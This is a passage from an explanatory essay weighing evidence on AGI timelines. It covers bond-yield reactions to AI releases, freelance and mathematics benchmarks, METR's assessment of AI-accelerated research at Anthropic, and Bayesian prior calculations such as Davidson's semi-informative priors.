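| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The good-news result is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, which includes more unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecasts moved and by how far yields moved. For 20-year bonds, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 over the shorter period and 0.17 over the longer one. No single release produced the pattern, but it becomes statistically insignificant when certain combinations of two or three releases are left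 out.

The size of the falls is a puzzle. In a simple model with γ = 2, the average release would have had to lower either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. For the risk to fall that far, investors must have put it at 2.93% a year or more in November 2022, which adds up to at least about 26% per decade. It is very hard to believe that they started with an estimate that high and then steadily lowered it as AI improved.

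Andrews and Farboodi also find their figures surprisingly large and don't insist on this model. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but by "transformative" they mean having a large and lasting effect on living standards. That is a much weaker condition than growth of 30% a year, and AI could meet it without being AGI.

### Why good news might lower yields

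Yields might have fallen because investors expect faster growth to improve the US government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, points out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, making government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

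They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. If the effect is proportional, each release needed to raise expected annual growth by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall. On this account, bond investors have been reacting to the prospect of slightly better public finances, so the fall in yields is very weak evidence about AGI.

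Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this explanation. If AI made US debt safer, insurance against a US government default should become cheaper around good-news releases, but they found no strong pattern of this. Kung and Paron's explanation also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. The surpluses of the late 1990s disappeared within a few years, after tax cuts in 2001 and 2003.

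Two other explanations depend on how AI changes the distribution of wealth. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky investments such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to lose out, so they want to save more and will accept a lower return. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, wealthy people save a larger share of their money, so when AI makes them wealthier, total saving rises and interest rates fall, without anyone having to become poorer as in Maresca's model.

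In their original post, Chow and colleagues argued that inequality would only dampen the rise in rates, because rich investors have more influence on prices and an economy can't grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca in effect replies that the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who gain. Nobody knows which is right, because no such economy has ever existed. A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise well in advance. Blockworks reports him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

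Professionals who work with interest rates also disagree. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* notes that a growing share of central bankers expect AI to raise the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. PIMCO, a large bond investor, thinks AI may lower it for some years, through cautious saving and better public finances. If investors like PIMCO came to expect transformative AI, they might buy bonds and push yields down, whereas Chow and colleagues expected the same belief to push yields up.

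### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning their makers keep the inner workings private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It covered 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases but rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones. For all the releases together, the change was close to zero.

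This would be strange if bond investors were reacting to how close AGI is, because forecasts of AGI's arrival date moved in much the same way around both kinds of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved those forecasts earlier and releases that moved them later, which conflicts with the split that Andrews and Farboodi found. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or expect more companies to borrow to run such models themselves. The release dates may also have coincided with other news by chance.

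Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies whose main models were open. Of Björkegren's two results, the rise in yields around open releases is also the less certain. Still, a pattern that changes so much with the choice of models is a poor basis for inferring when investors expect AGI.

### What companies' spending implies about rates

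Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, used AI companies' spending to infer what they must expect from AI, and then worked out how those expectations should affect interest rates. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter assumed that these companies are spending sensibly, so that their last dollar of investment just breaks even. For this to hold, productivity in the AI sector has to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

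They then allowed for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years near the end of the decade. AI adds about 5% to American output by 2030 with no further jump, 20% with one, and 58% with two. In the long run, they expect growth of about 7% a year.

Halperin told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates. Wachter and Wachter's main estimate is a rise of only about half a point in total, because investors facing such an uncertain future want safe savings. In the scenario where AI comes to dominate the economy, the safe rate rises by nearly two points if people are only slightly averse to risk, and by less than a tenth of a point if they are highly averse. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, which might lower observed yields by another 0.2 to 0.4 points.

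Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* objects that if companies are spending too much, perhaps because each fears losing a race, productivity will rise less than their spending implies. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies are right, so the paper's growth figures can't be evidence for that assumption. Its result for interest rates is more useful here, because it holds even if the growth never comes. Investors could *expect* an enormous AI boom and still accept real rates close to today's.

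### Real rates in 2026

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the US 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thinks such rates rule out only the extreme case, in which investors confidently expect something like 30% growth soon. Even 5% growth, which would be astonishing for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

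The rate would also be 2.75% if investors would accept 2.4% without AI and gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A rate of 2.75% is therefore compatible with considerable belief in AGI, but it is still slight evidence against AGI being near. Suppose long-term real rates have a 90% chance of being below 3% if AGI is more than ten years away, and a 70% chance if it is closer, because investors could be slow to notice, expect only modest growth or save more out of caution. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, which would lower a 10% estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years to 8%, and a 50% estimate to 44%.

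Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. In March, Halperin attributed the rise mainly to central banks fighting inflation, so it is not clearly the signal that Chow and colleagues were waiting for. He thought that AI companies' borrowing was probably adding to the rise, and gave the example of a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had sold to pay for data centres. In September he told Roytburg that AI investment, by then around 2% of American output a year, explained some of the rise, but he gave no figure.

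The timing suggests that AI investment can't explain most of the rise in the 30-year real rate. The rate had climbed from below zero to 1.6% by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter studied invested about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, and their spending took off only in 2024. The rate rose a little over one percentage point more between the end of 2022 and March 2026, and everything else that affects interest rates could have contributed to that increase too.

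Any part of the rise that comes from AI companies' borrowing differs from the rise Chow and colleagues predicted. They expected rates to go up because ordinary savers thought they would soon either be rich or die. Rates also go up when a few companies borrow huge sums to build data centres, whatever savers believe about AGI. Someone who has already counted that spending as evidence that AGI is near shouldn't count its effect on interest rates as further evidence.

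## What direct measurements of AI add

Talk and prices matter less when people can check for themselves what AI can do. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, its employee Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an initial suspicion that the share offering had something to do with the announcement. But Alpöge had written the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. People could then accept the proof regardless of what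 Anthropic gained from being believed.

Anyone who knows that the proof is correct learns nothing more from Alpöge's announcement. If every claim about AI were this easy to check, hype would be no evidence for people who kept up with the results. Claims about how close AI is to AGI are harder to check, because no test measures that directly and AI companies keep some of the best evidence private.

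### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do the paid work that people do at a computer. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

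In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in a test by Mazeika and colleagues. Agents submitted corrupted files, sets of drawings in which a house changed shape, and in one case eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about 95 of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private so that companies can't train their models on them.

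Anyone who treated the 2.5% as evidence against near AGI should treat the rise as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on the projects that AI still fails. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10, and another 27-fold increase would bring the score to about 95%. But the remaining projects may need some ability that AI still lacks, in which case the score could stall well below that.

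A perfect score wouldn't establish AGI either. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could complete every project and still be worse than people at those jobs. They also argue that an AI able to do all remote work, without being tailored to the test, would probably have many of the general skills that let people learn new jobs.

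### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond matching professionals. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Ranking problems by mentions helps exclude easy ones that nobody had bothered to solve.

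Many results came from a single release in October, when OpenAI published results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Solving even one of the harder problems could make a human mathematician's career.

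The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than most of these because people had named the problem in advance. If AI solves a few hundred problems out of thousands, those may just be the ones that suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, says this was the one mathematical result people had singled out as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as adding that a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

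Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI good at anything people can test definitively, including the work of improving AI. *Understanding AI* takes that possibility seriously but also describes another, in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding. An AI can use a proof checker to find out thousands of times a day whether its argument works, but nobody can test thousands of weddings. The mathematical results are therefore very strong evidence about tasks with checkable answers, and much weaker evidence about the other things AGI would have to do.

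### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated how fast the company's models were improving. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

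Overall, METR judges that progress on *well-specified tasks*, those with a clear goal, has about doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration now comes from AI helping with the research.

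The figure could overstate or understate progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

People can accept METR's estimate and still disagree about AGI by decades, because knowing how fast AI is improving doesn't tell them how far it has to go. This table shows how long AGI would take, depending on how many years of progress at the old pace it still needs:

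| Years needed at the old pace | If the pace stays doubled | If it also doubles every year from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 3.4 years |
| 60 | 30 years | 4.9 years |

If the pace stays doubled, the first and last rows are 27 years apart. If it keeps doubling, they are only about three years apart, and even someone who thought AGI was 60 years off should expect it soon. Whether the acceleration will continue therefore matters more than whether it has happened. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The last column also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks eventually leads to AGI, which people like the critics of Patel's forecast dispute.

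### Much more code, somewhat faster research

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Respondents gave them little thought, and the answers describe individual output rather than the company's progress.

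METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* recounts. AI has improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a reason to be careful with polls. When Anthropic reported its earlier estimate of a fourfold gain, Redwood Research asked the company, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it.

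The 12 and the 2 could both be right, though. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding 12 times faster. The project would then take about 54 hours, so research would go less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. METR's Thomas Kwa similarly argues that far more code need not mean far more progress, but he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

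The same limit applies to ordinary software companies. Suppose coding is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, by a factor of 2.8, a job that took 100 hours would take 77, so the company could release only about 30% more programs.

The evidence on companies' returns is older, but it also points to modest effects. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a 2025 study in which only a minority of companies reported meaningful returns from AI, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. AI has improved greatly since then, so both may understate its effects today. The mathematical results may take even longer to affect the economy. Aaronson (2026),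 in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas.

Companies are nonetheless paying much more for AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Buyers must expect some benefit, even if it hasn't reached their profits. Some may be wrong, and others may be passing savings from AI on to their own customers because their competitors use AI too.

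AI's weak economic effects are only slight evidence against near AGI, much like today's interest rates, though doubters often take them as a sign that AGI is far away. As with the research project, if AI makes 90% of a job instant and people still have to do the rest, the job goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes a hundred times faster. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent, so the effects could look modest until shortly before AGI. They still count slightly against near AGI because modest effects would be even more likely if AGI were thirty years away.

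### Has AGI already arrived?

Modest returns are much stronger evidence against the claim that AGI is *already here*. If companies could buy a system that did nearly any office job as well as a person, most should see meaningful returns, at least after a year or two. Defenders of the claim can reply that AGI is newer than the 2025 study, or that companies are slow to make use of it. They need such a reply only if AGI, as they define it, would be expected to produce those returns.

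Huang's test in March 2026 was whether AI could create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention it when he declared in September that OpenAI's Astra model was AGI. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI, or an AI alone, has done it. The test is also odd, because an AI could pass it with a single hit product while failing at most ordinary jobs, and because most people, who certainly have general intelligence, will never found a billion-dollar company.

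A stricter definition requires AI to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a ten-point list. To pass, an AI would have to complete tasks such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Few well-educated adults could write that screenplay, so parts of the list demand more than the definition does. The video game is a fairer test because it requires learning something new quickly, as people do in almost every job.

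Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", although he finds the models astounding. He had just asked one to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Most offices would not keep an assistant who needed that much supervision. One chore is hardly a scientific test, but it illustrates what people on his side of the argument mean.

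In 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of their evidence was success at the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that AGI originally meant flexible ability across a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and that a high score on a known test doesn't demonstrate that ability. Companies have strong reasons to train their models for the tests, and a model trained that way can fail when conditions change slightly.

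They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do it even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason about people as we do. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, the models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This supports fergusq's complaint that language models can't tell what they are unable to do.

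Quattrociocchi and his co-authors wrote before the autumn's mathematical results, which have weakened one of their arguments. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they dismissed AI's early proofs as quick recombinations of existing techniques. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Claude and Alpöge have since proved it.

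The pigeon argument has a more basic limit. If AGI means matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks, an AI that did so would be AGI however it worked inside. A strange inner process matters only as a reason to expect failures on tasks that nobody has tested yet. Those possible failures are good grounds for doubting that a few high scores amount to AGI, but the doubt weakens as the tests get broader. The Remote Labor Index is much broader than the Turing test, and the best AI still fails most of it, so AGI has not arrived by the definition most people in this debate use.

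### What outsiders still can't check

Someone who follows these results closely needs other people's opinions about AGI less, but still needs them to some extent. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages on Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative but left its main conclusions in place. Readers of the public version therefore know what METR believes but not most of its reasons, which Infobae says forces them to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

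Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is plausible, but a company about to sell shares might also like the public to hear that its progress had doubled without seeing the weak points in the evidence. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. METR is more guarded, saying that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

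METR's claims deserve more weight than Anthropic's. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It has also criticised Anthropic, finding in May 2026 that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

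Suppose the public test scores leave you 60% confident that Anthropic's progress has sped up substantially, and you think METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if progress had sped up that much and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If METR does report a doubling, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and your confidence should rise to 87%. METR's opinion would have added almost nothing if Anthropic had published everything and you had understood it all. Most of the gain in confidence concerns the speed of progress, and only some of it carries over to the date of AGI, for the reasons shown in the table of waiting times.

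Unreleased models are a large part of what outsiders miss. Zvi thinks Anthropic's internal models make it untenable to argue that ability jumped once without lasting acceleration, though he notes that someone looking only at the company's public models could argue this. The Indian Express reports that three of the internal models finished training between July and October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI also hasn't told outsiders which of the 4,000 mathematical problems its model failed to solve. A list of those failures might reveal more about the model's limits than another hundred proofs.

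Companies' actions can help fill these gaps. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. An outsider who saw this spending at the time would have had good evidence that a well-informed rival took the rumour seriously. But the same article calls these results an unusual form of marketing, so OpenAI may also have been paying for publicity.

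Insiders can also mislead by understating their progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold the company had set itself. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to exaggerate its progress, but if it has promised to take precautions at a certain speed, it also has a reason to report a figure just below that speed. A reader who automatically discounted Anthropic's claims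 about its progress would have moved further from the truth in August.

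## Starting probabilities and how much evidence they demand

A likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the METR example, raises a starting probability of 60% to 87%, but raises one of 0.1% only to 0.45%. People who agree about every piece of evidence on AGI can therefore still reach very different conclusions, and much of the argument over the burden of proof is about their starting probabilities.

Bayes' rule turns that burden into a number:

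**likelihood ratio needed = odds claimed ÷ starting odds**

Suppose someone claims that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. To agree, a listener who starts at 2% (1 to 49) needs evidence that is about 12 times as likely if AGI will arrive in that period as if it won't. For a listener who starts at 10% (1 to 9), the ratio only has to be 2.25.

### Learning from years of failure

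In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for a starting probability that uses almost no knowledge of AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

The method adapts an old puzzle. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts at 50% and climbs towards certainty with each sunrise. If you treat every year without AGI like a sunrise, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Hardly anyone would expect so ambitious a project to succeed that fast, so Davidson lets the user choose a lower first-year chance. The model then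 works like this:

1. AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year of research, but nobody knows what that chance is.
2. Before research starts, your best guess for the first year is 1/N. Davidson's central choice is N = 300.
3. Each failure suggests that the problem is harder than you thought. After n failed years, your guess for the next year falls to 1/(N + n). From 1956 to the start of 2026 there were 70 failed years, so the guess for 2026 is 1/370.
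4. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves 369/379.
5. The chance of AGI in those ten years is what remains, 10/379, or about 2.6%.

For any number of future years m, the chance of success is **m/(N − 1 + n + m)**.

The odds in the example are 10 to 369, a probability of 2.6%. Reaching 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 4, and reaching 50% takes about 37. The invented ratio for an AI boom in an earlier section was 1.6. Reaching 50% would take about eight independent pieces of evidence of that strength.

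Seventy years of failure make little difference to someone who never expected quick success. Someone who started with N = 300 would have given AGI a 3.2% chance of arriving within ten years, and would now give it 2.6%. Failure matters much more to an optimist. Someone who used Laplace's rule would have started with a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, and would now give it 12%. Davidson concludes that people who think AGI is very unlikely soon can't justify that view with past failures. They must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

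### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Nearly everything depends on N, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. Statisticians call such a group of comparable cases a *reference class*. He used four, and considers all of the resulting arguments fairly weak. Putting his first-year chances into the formula for 2026 to 2036 gives:

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI in ten years | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
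|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build: optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% | 12 |
| The same: conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| The same: lowest defensible | 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 307 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% | At least 17 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | At least 20 |
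| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | 24 |

The highest and lowest figures in the table come from the same reference class. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years, but people remember the successes, and AGI may be harder than any of them. How much to correct for these two problems is a matter of judgement, and the ratio needed ranges from 12 to 307 depending on the correction.

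The data are best for the mathematical conjectures, though Davidson thinks they resemble AGI least. His rate of about 1 in 170 a year came from a period before AI began solving such problems in large numbers, so even if it was accurate then, it is a less reliable guide now.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably give AGI a much lower chance. He answers that most of these had no serious research field, and that human brains already prove that general intelligence is possible.

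The choice of start date matters less if each year is weighted by how much technology or the economy advanced. Davidson's 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 counts from 1956, but one could start at 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. With weighting, the earlier start lowers the estimate only to around 3%, because all the years before 1956 count for about 140 to 220 modern ones. Counting every year equally would lower it to 0.2%, but technology changed so slowly in ancient times that a year then was hardly a full attempt.

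### Counting researchers and computers

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is a bigger attempt to build AGI than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total work ever done on AI as one attempt, instead of each calendar year. His best evidence suggested that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many 1% steps as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field.

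Multiplying the years in the formula by 2.5 turns the 70 failed years into 175 and the next ten into 25, so the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 25/499, or 5%. The extra future attempts raise the estimate more than the extra past failures lower it. Reaching 50% now takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 instead of 37.

Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run as an attempt gave a still higher central estimate of 15% by 2036. Davidson assumed that by then the price of computation would fall a hundredfold and the largest training run would cost around $1 billion, up from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3. The estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to the view that serious attempts began only when computers could roughly match a brain.

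Davidson averaged the three ways of counting, assumed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036. Other choices he found reasonable gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The 8% that people still quote covers the sixteen years from 2020, many of which have passed. Davidson also calculated that the estimate should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. That is the better figure to quote now, though it relies on forecasts of researchers and spending made before the AI boom, so a new calculation would probably give a higher one.

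### What the model leaves out

A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called the whole approach useless. The reader objected that there is no clear "first trial" at building AGI, and no reason why we should infer anything about later trials from its chance of success.

Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of separate attempts. He tested versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, which makes success in 1957 nearly impossible. After about fifty years, the yearly chances of success in these versions were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results were this close because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained, so there might be only one left.

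Someone who does know what is missing can get a very different answer. Suppose AGI needs three more independent breakthroughs, each with a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of all three is then 0.8%, and with five it would be 0.03%. This may explain fergusq's view that AGI is very unlikely soon because current models lack particular abilities. But the calculation assumes the breakthroughs are independent, and the same researchers, chips and ideas might produce several of them together.

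Mathers had the opposite intuition, that AGI was probably fewer than twenty jumps away if each was as large as the recent ones, but he admitted that he had little evidence for this. Davidson's prior suits people in Mathers's position. It is much less useful to anyone who can tell how far away AGI is, and it is probably too high for the next few years because it ignores all the things that AI can't yet do.

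### Dividing up a century

The forum exchange began from much rougher priors. Fergusq reasoned that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so each must have a probability "way less than 1%". Mathers instead supposed that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years. Splitting that evenly gives each decade 2.5%, and cutting the next decade's share to a fifth still leaves 0.5%. He thought this was enough to worry about, given what AGI could do, though he conceded that 25% might be far too high.

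Fergusq's figure depends on how many decades are considered. Spreading the probability evenly over a thousand decades gives each 0.1%, but it also gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in the next hundred years. Anyone who finds that too low has to give at least some of those ten decades more than 0.1%.

Chappell objected to treating all decades alike because he expects superintelligence to follow a period of striking progress. He suggested imagining a list, written at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thought it would be "incredible" to deny that our own period would be on it. If superintelligence must follow one of those periods and each is equally likely, ours has a 1% or 2% chance.

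The same idea applies to Mathers's century. Suppose three of its ten decades have rapid progress and together get four fifths of the 25%. Each of them then has a 6.7% chance of AGI, while each of the other seven has 0.7%. fergusq disputed whether the present decade is one of the three. He pointed out that neural networks and the main methods for training them are old, and counted the transformer, from 2017, as the only major innovation of the past decade. He also compared science to a ladder with no visible top, where you can't infer how many steps are above you from how many are below.

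Fergusq may be right about the ladder, but it is hard to maintain after the autumn of 2026 that this is an ordinary decade for AI. That makes Chappell's 1% look modest, though it doesn't get anyone close to 50%:

| Starting point for the next ten years | Chance | Ratio needed for 1% | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fergusq, taking "way less than 1%" as 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 | 111 | 999 |
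| Mathers, after the fivefold cut | 0.5% | 2 | 22 | 199 |
| Mathers, before the cut | 2.5% | Already above | 4.3 | 39 |
| Davidson's formula, counting years | 2.6% | Already above | 4.1 | 37 |
| The same, counting researchers | 5% | Already above | 2.1 | 19 |

Fergusq was talking about superintelligence, a harder target, which explains some of the gap between his starting probability and the others'. But to reach any given probability, someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence about fifty times as strong as someone who starts at 5%.

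### The most important century

Karnofsky's 2021 essay, which rejected past AI hype as a reason for a massive burden of proof, also addressed much smaller priors. He suggested that when people find a forecast too wild, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at things that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says their start-up will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from all the others whose founders said the same.

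His own wild claim was a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. He started from his estimate of a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate science would arrive by 2100. If it did, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the loss of human control and 17% for all three.

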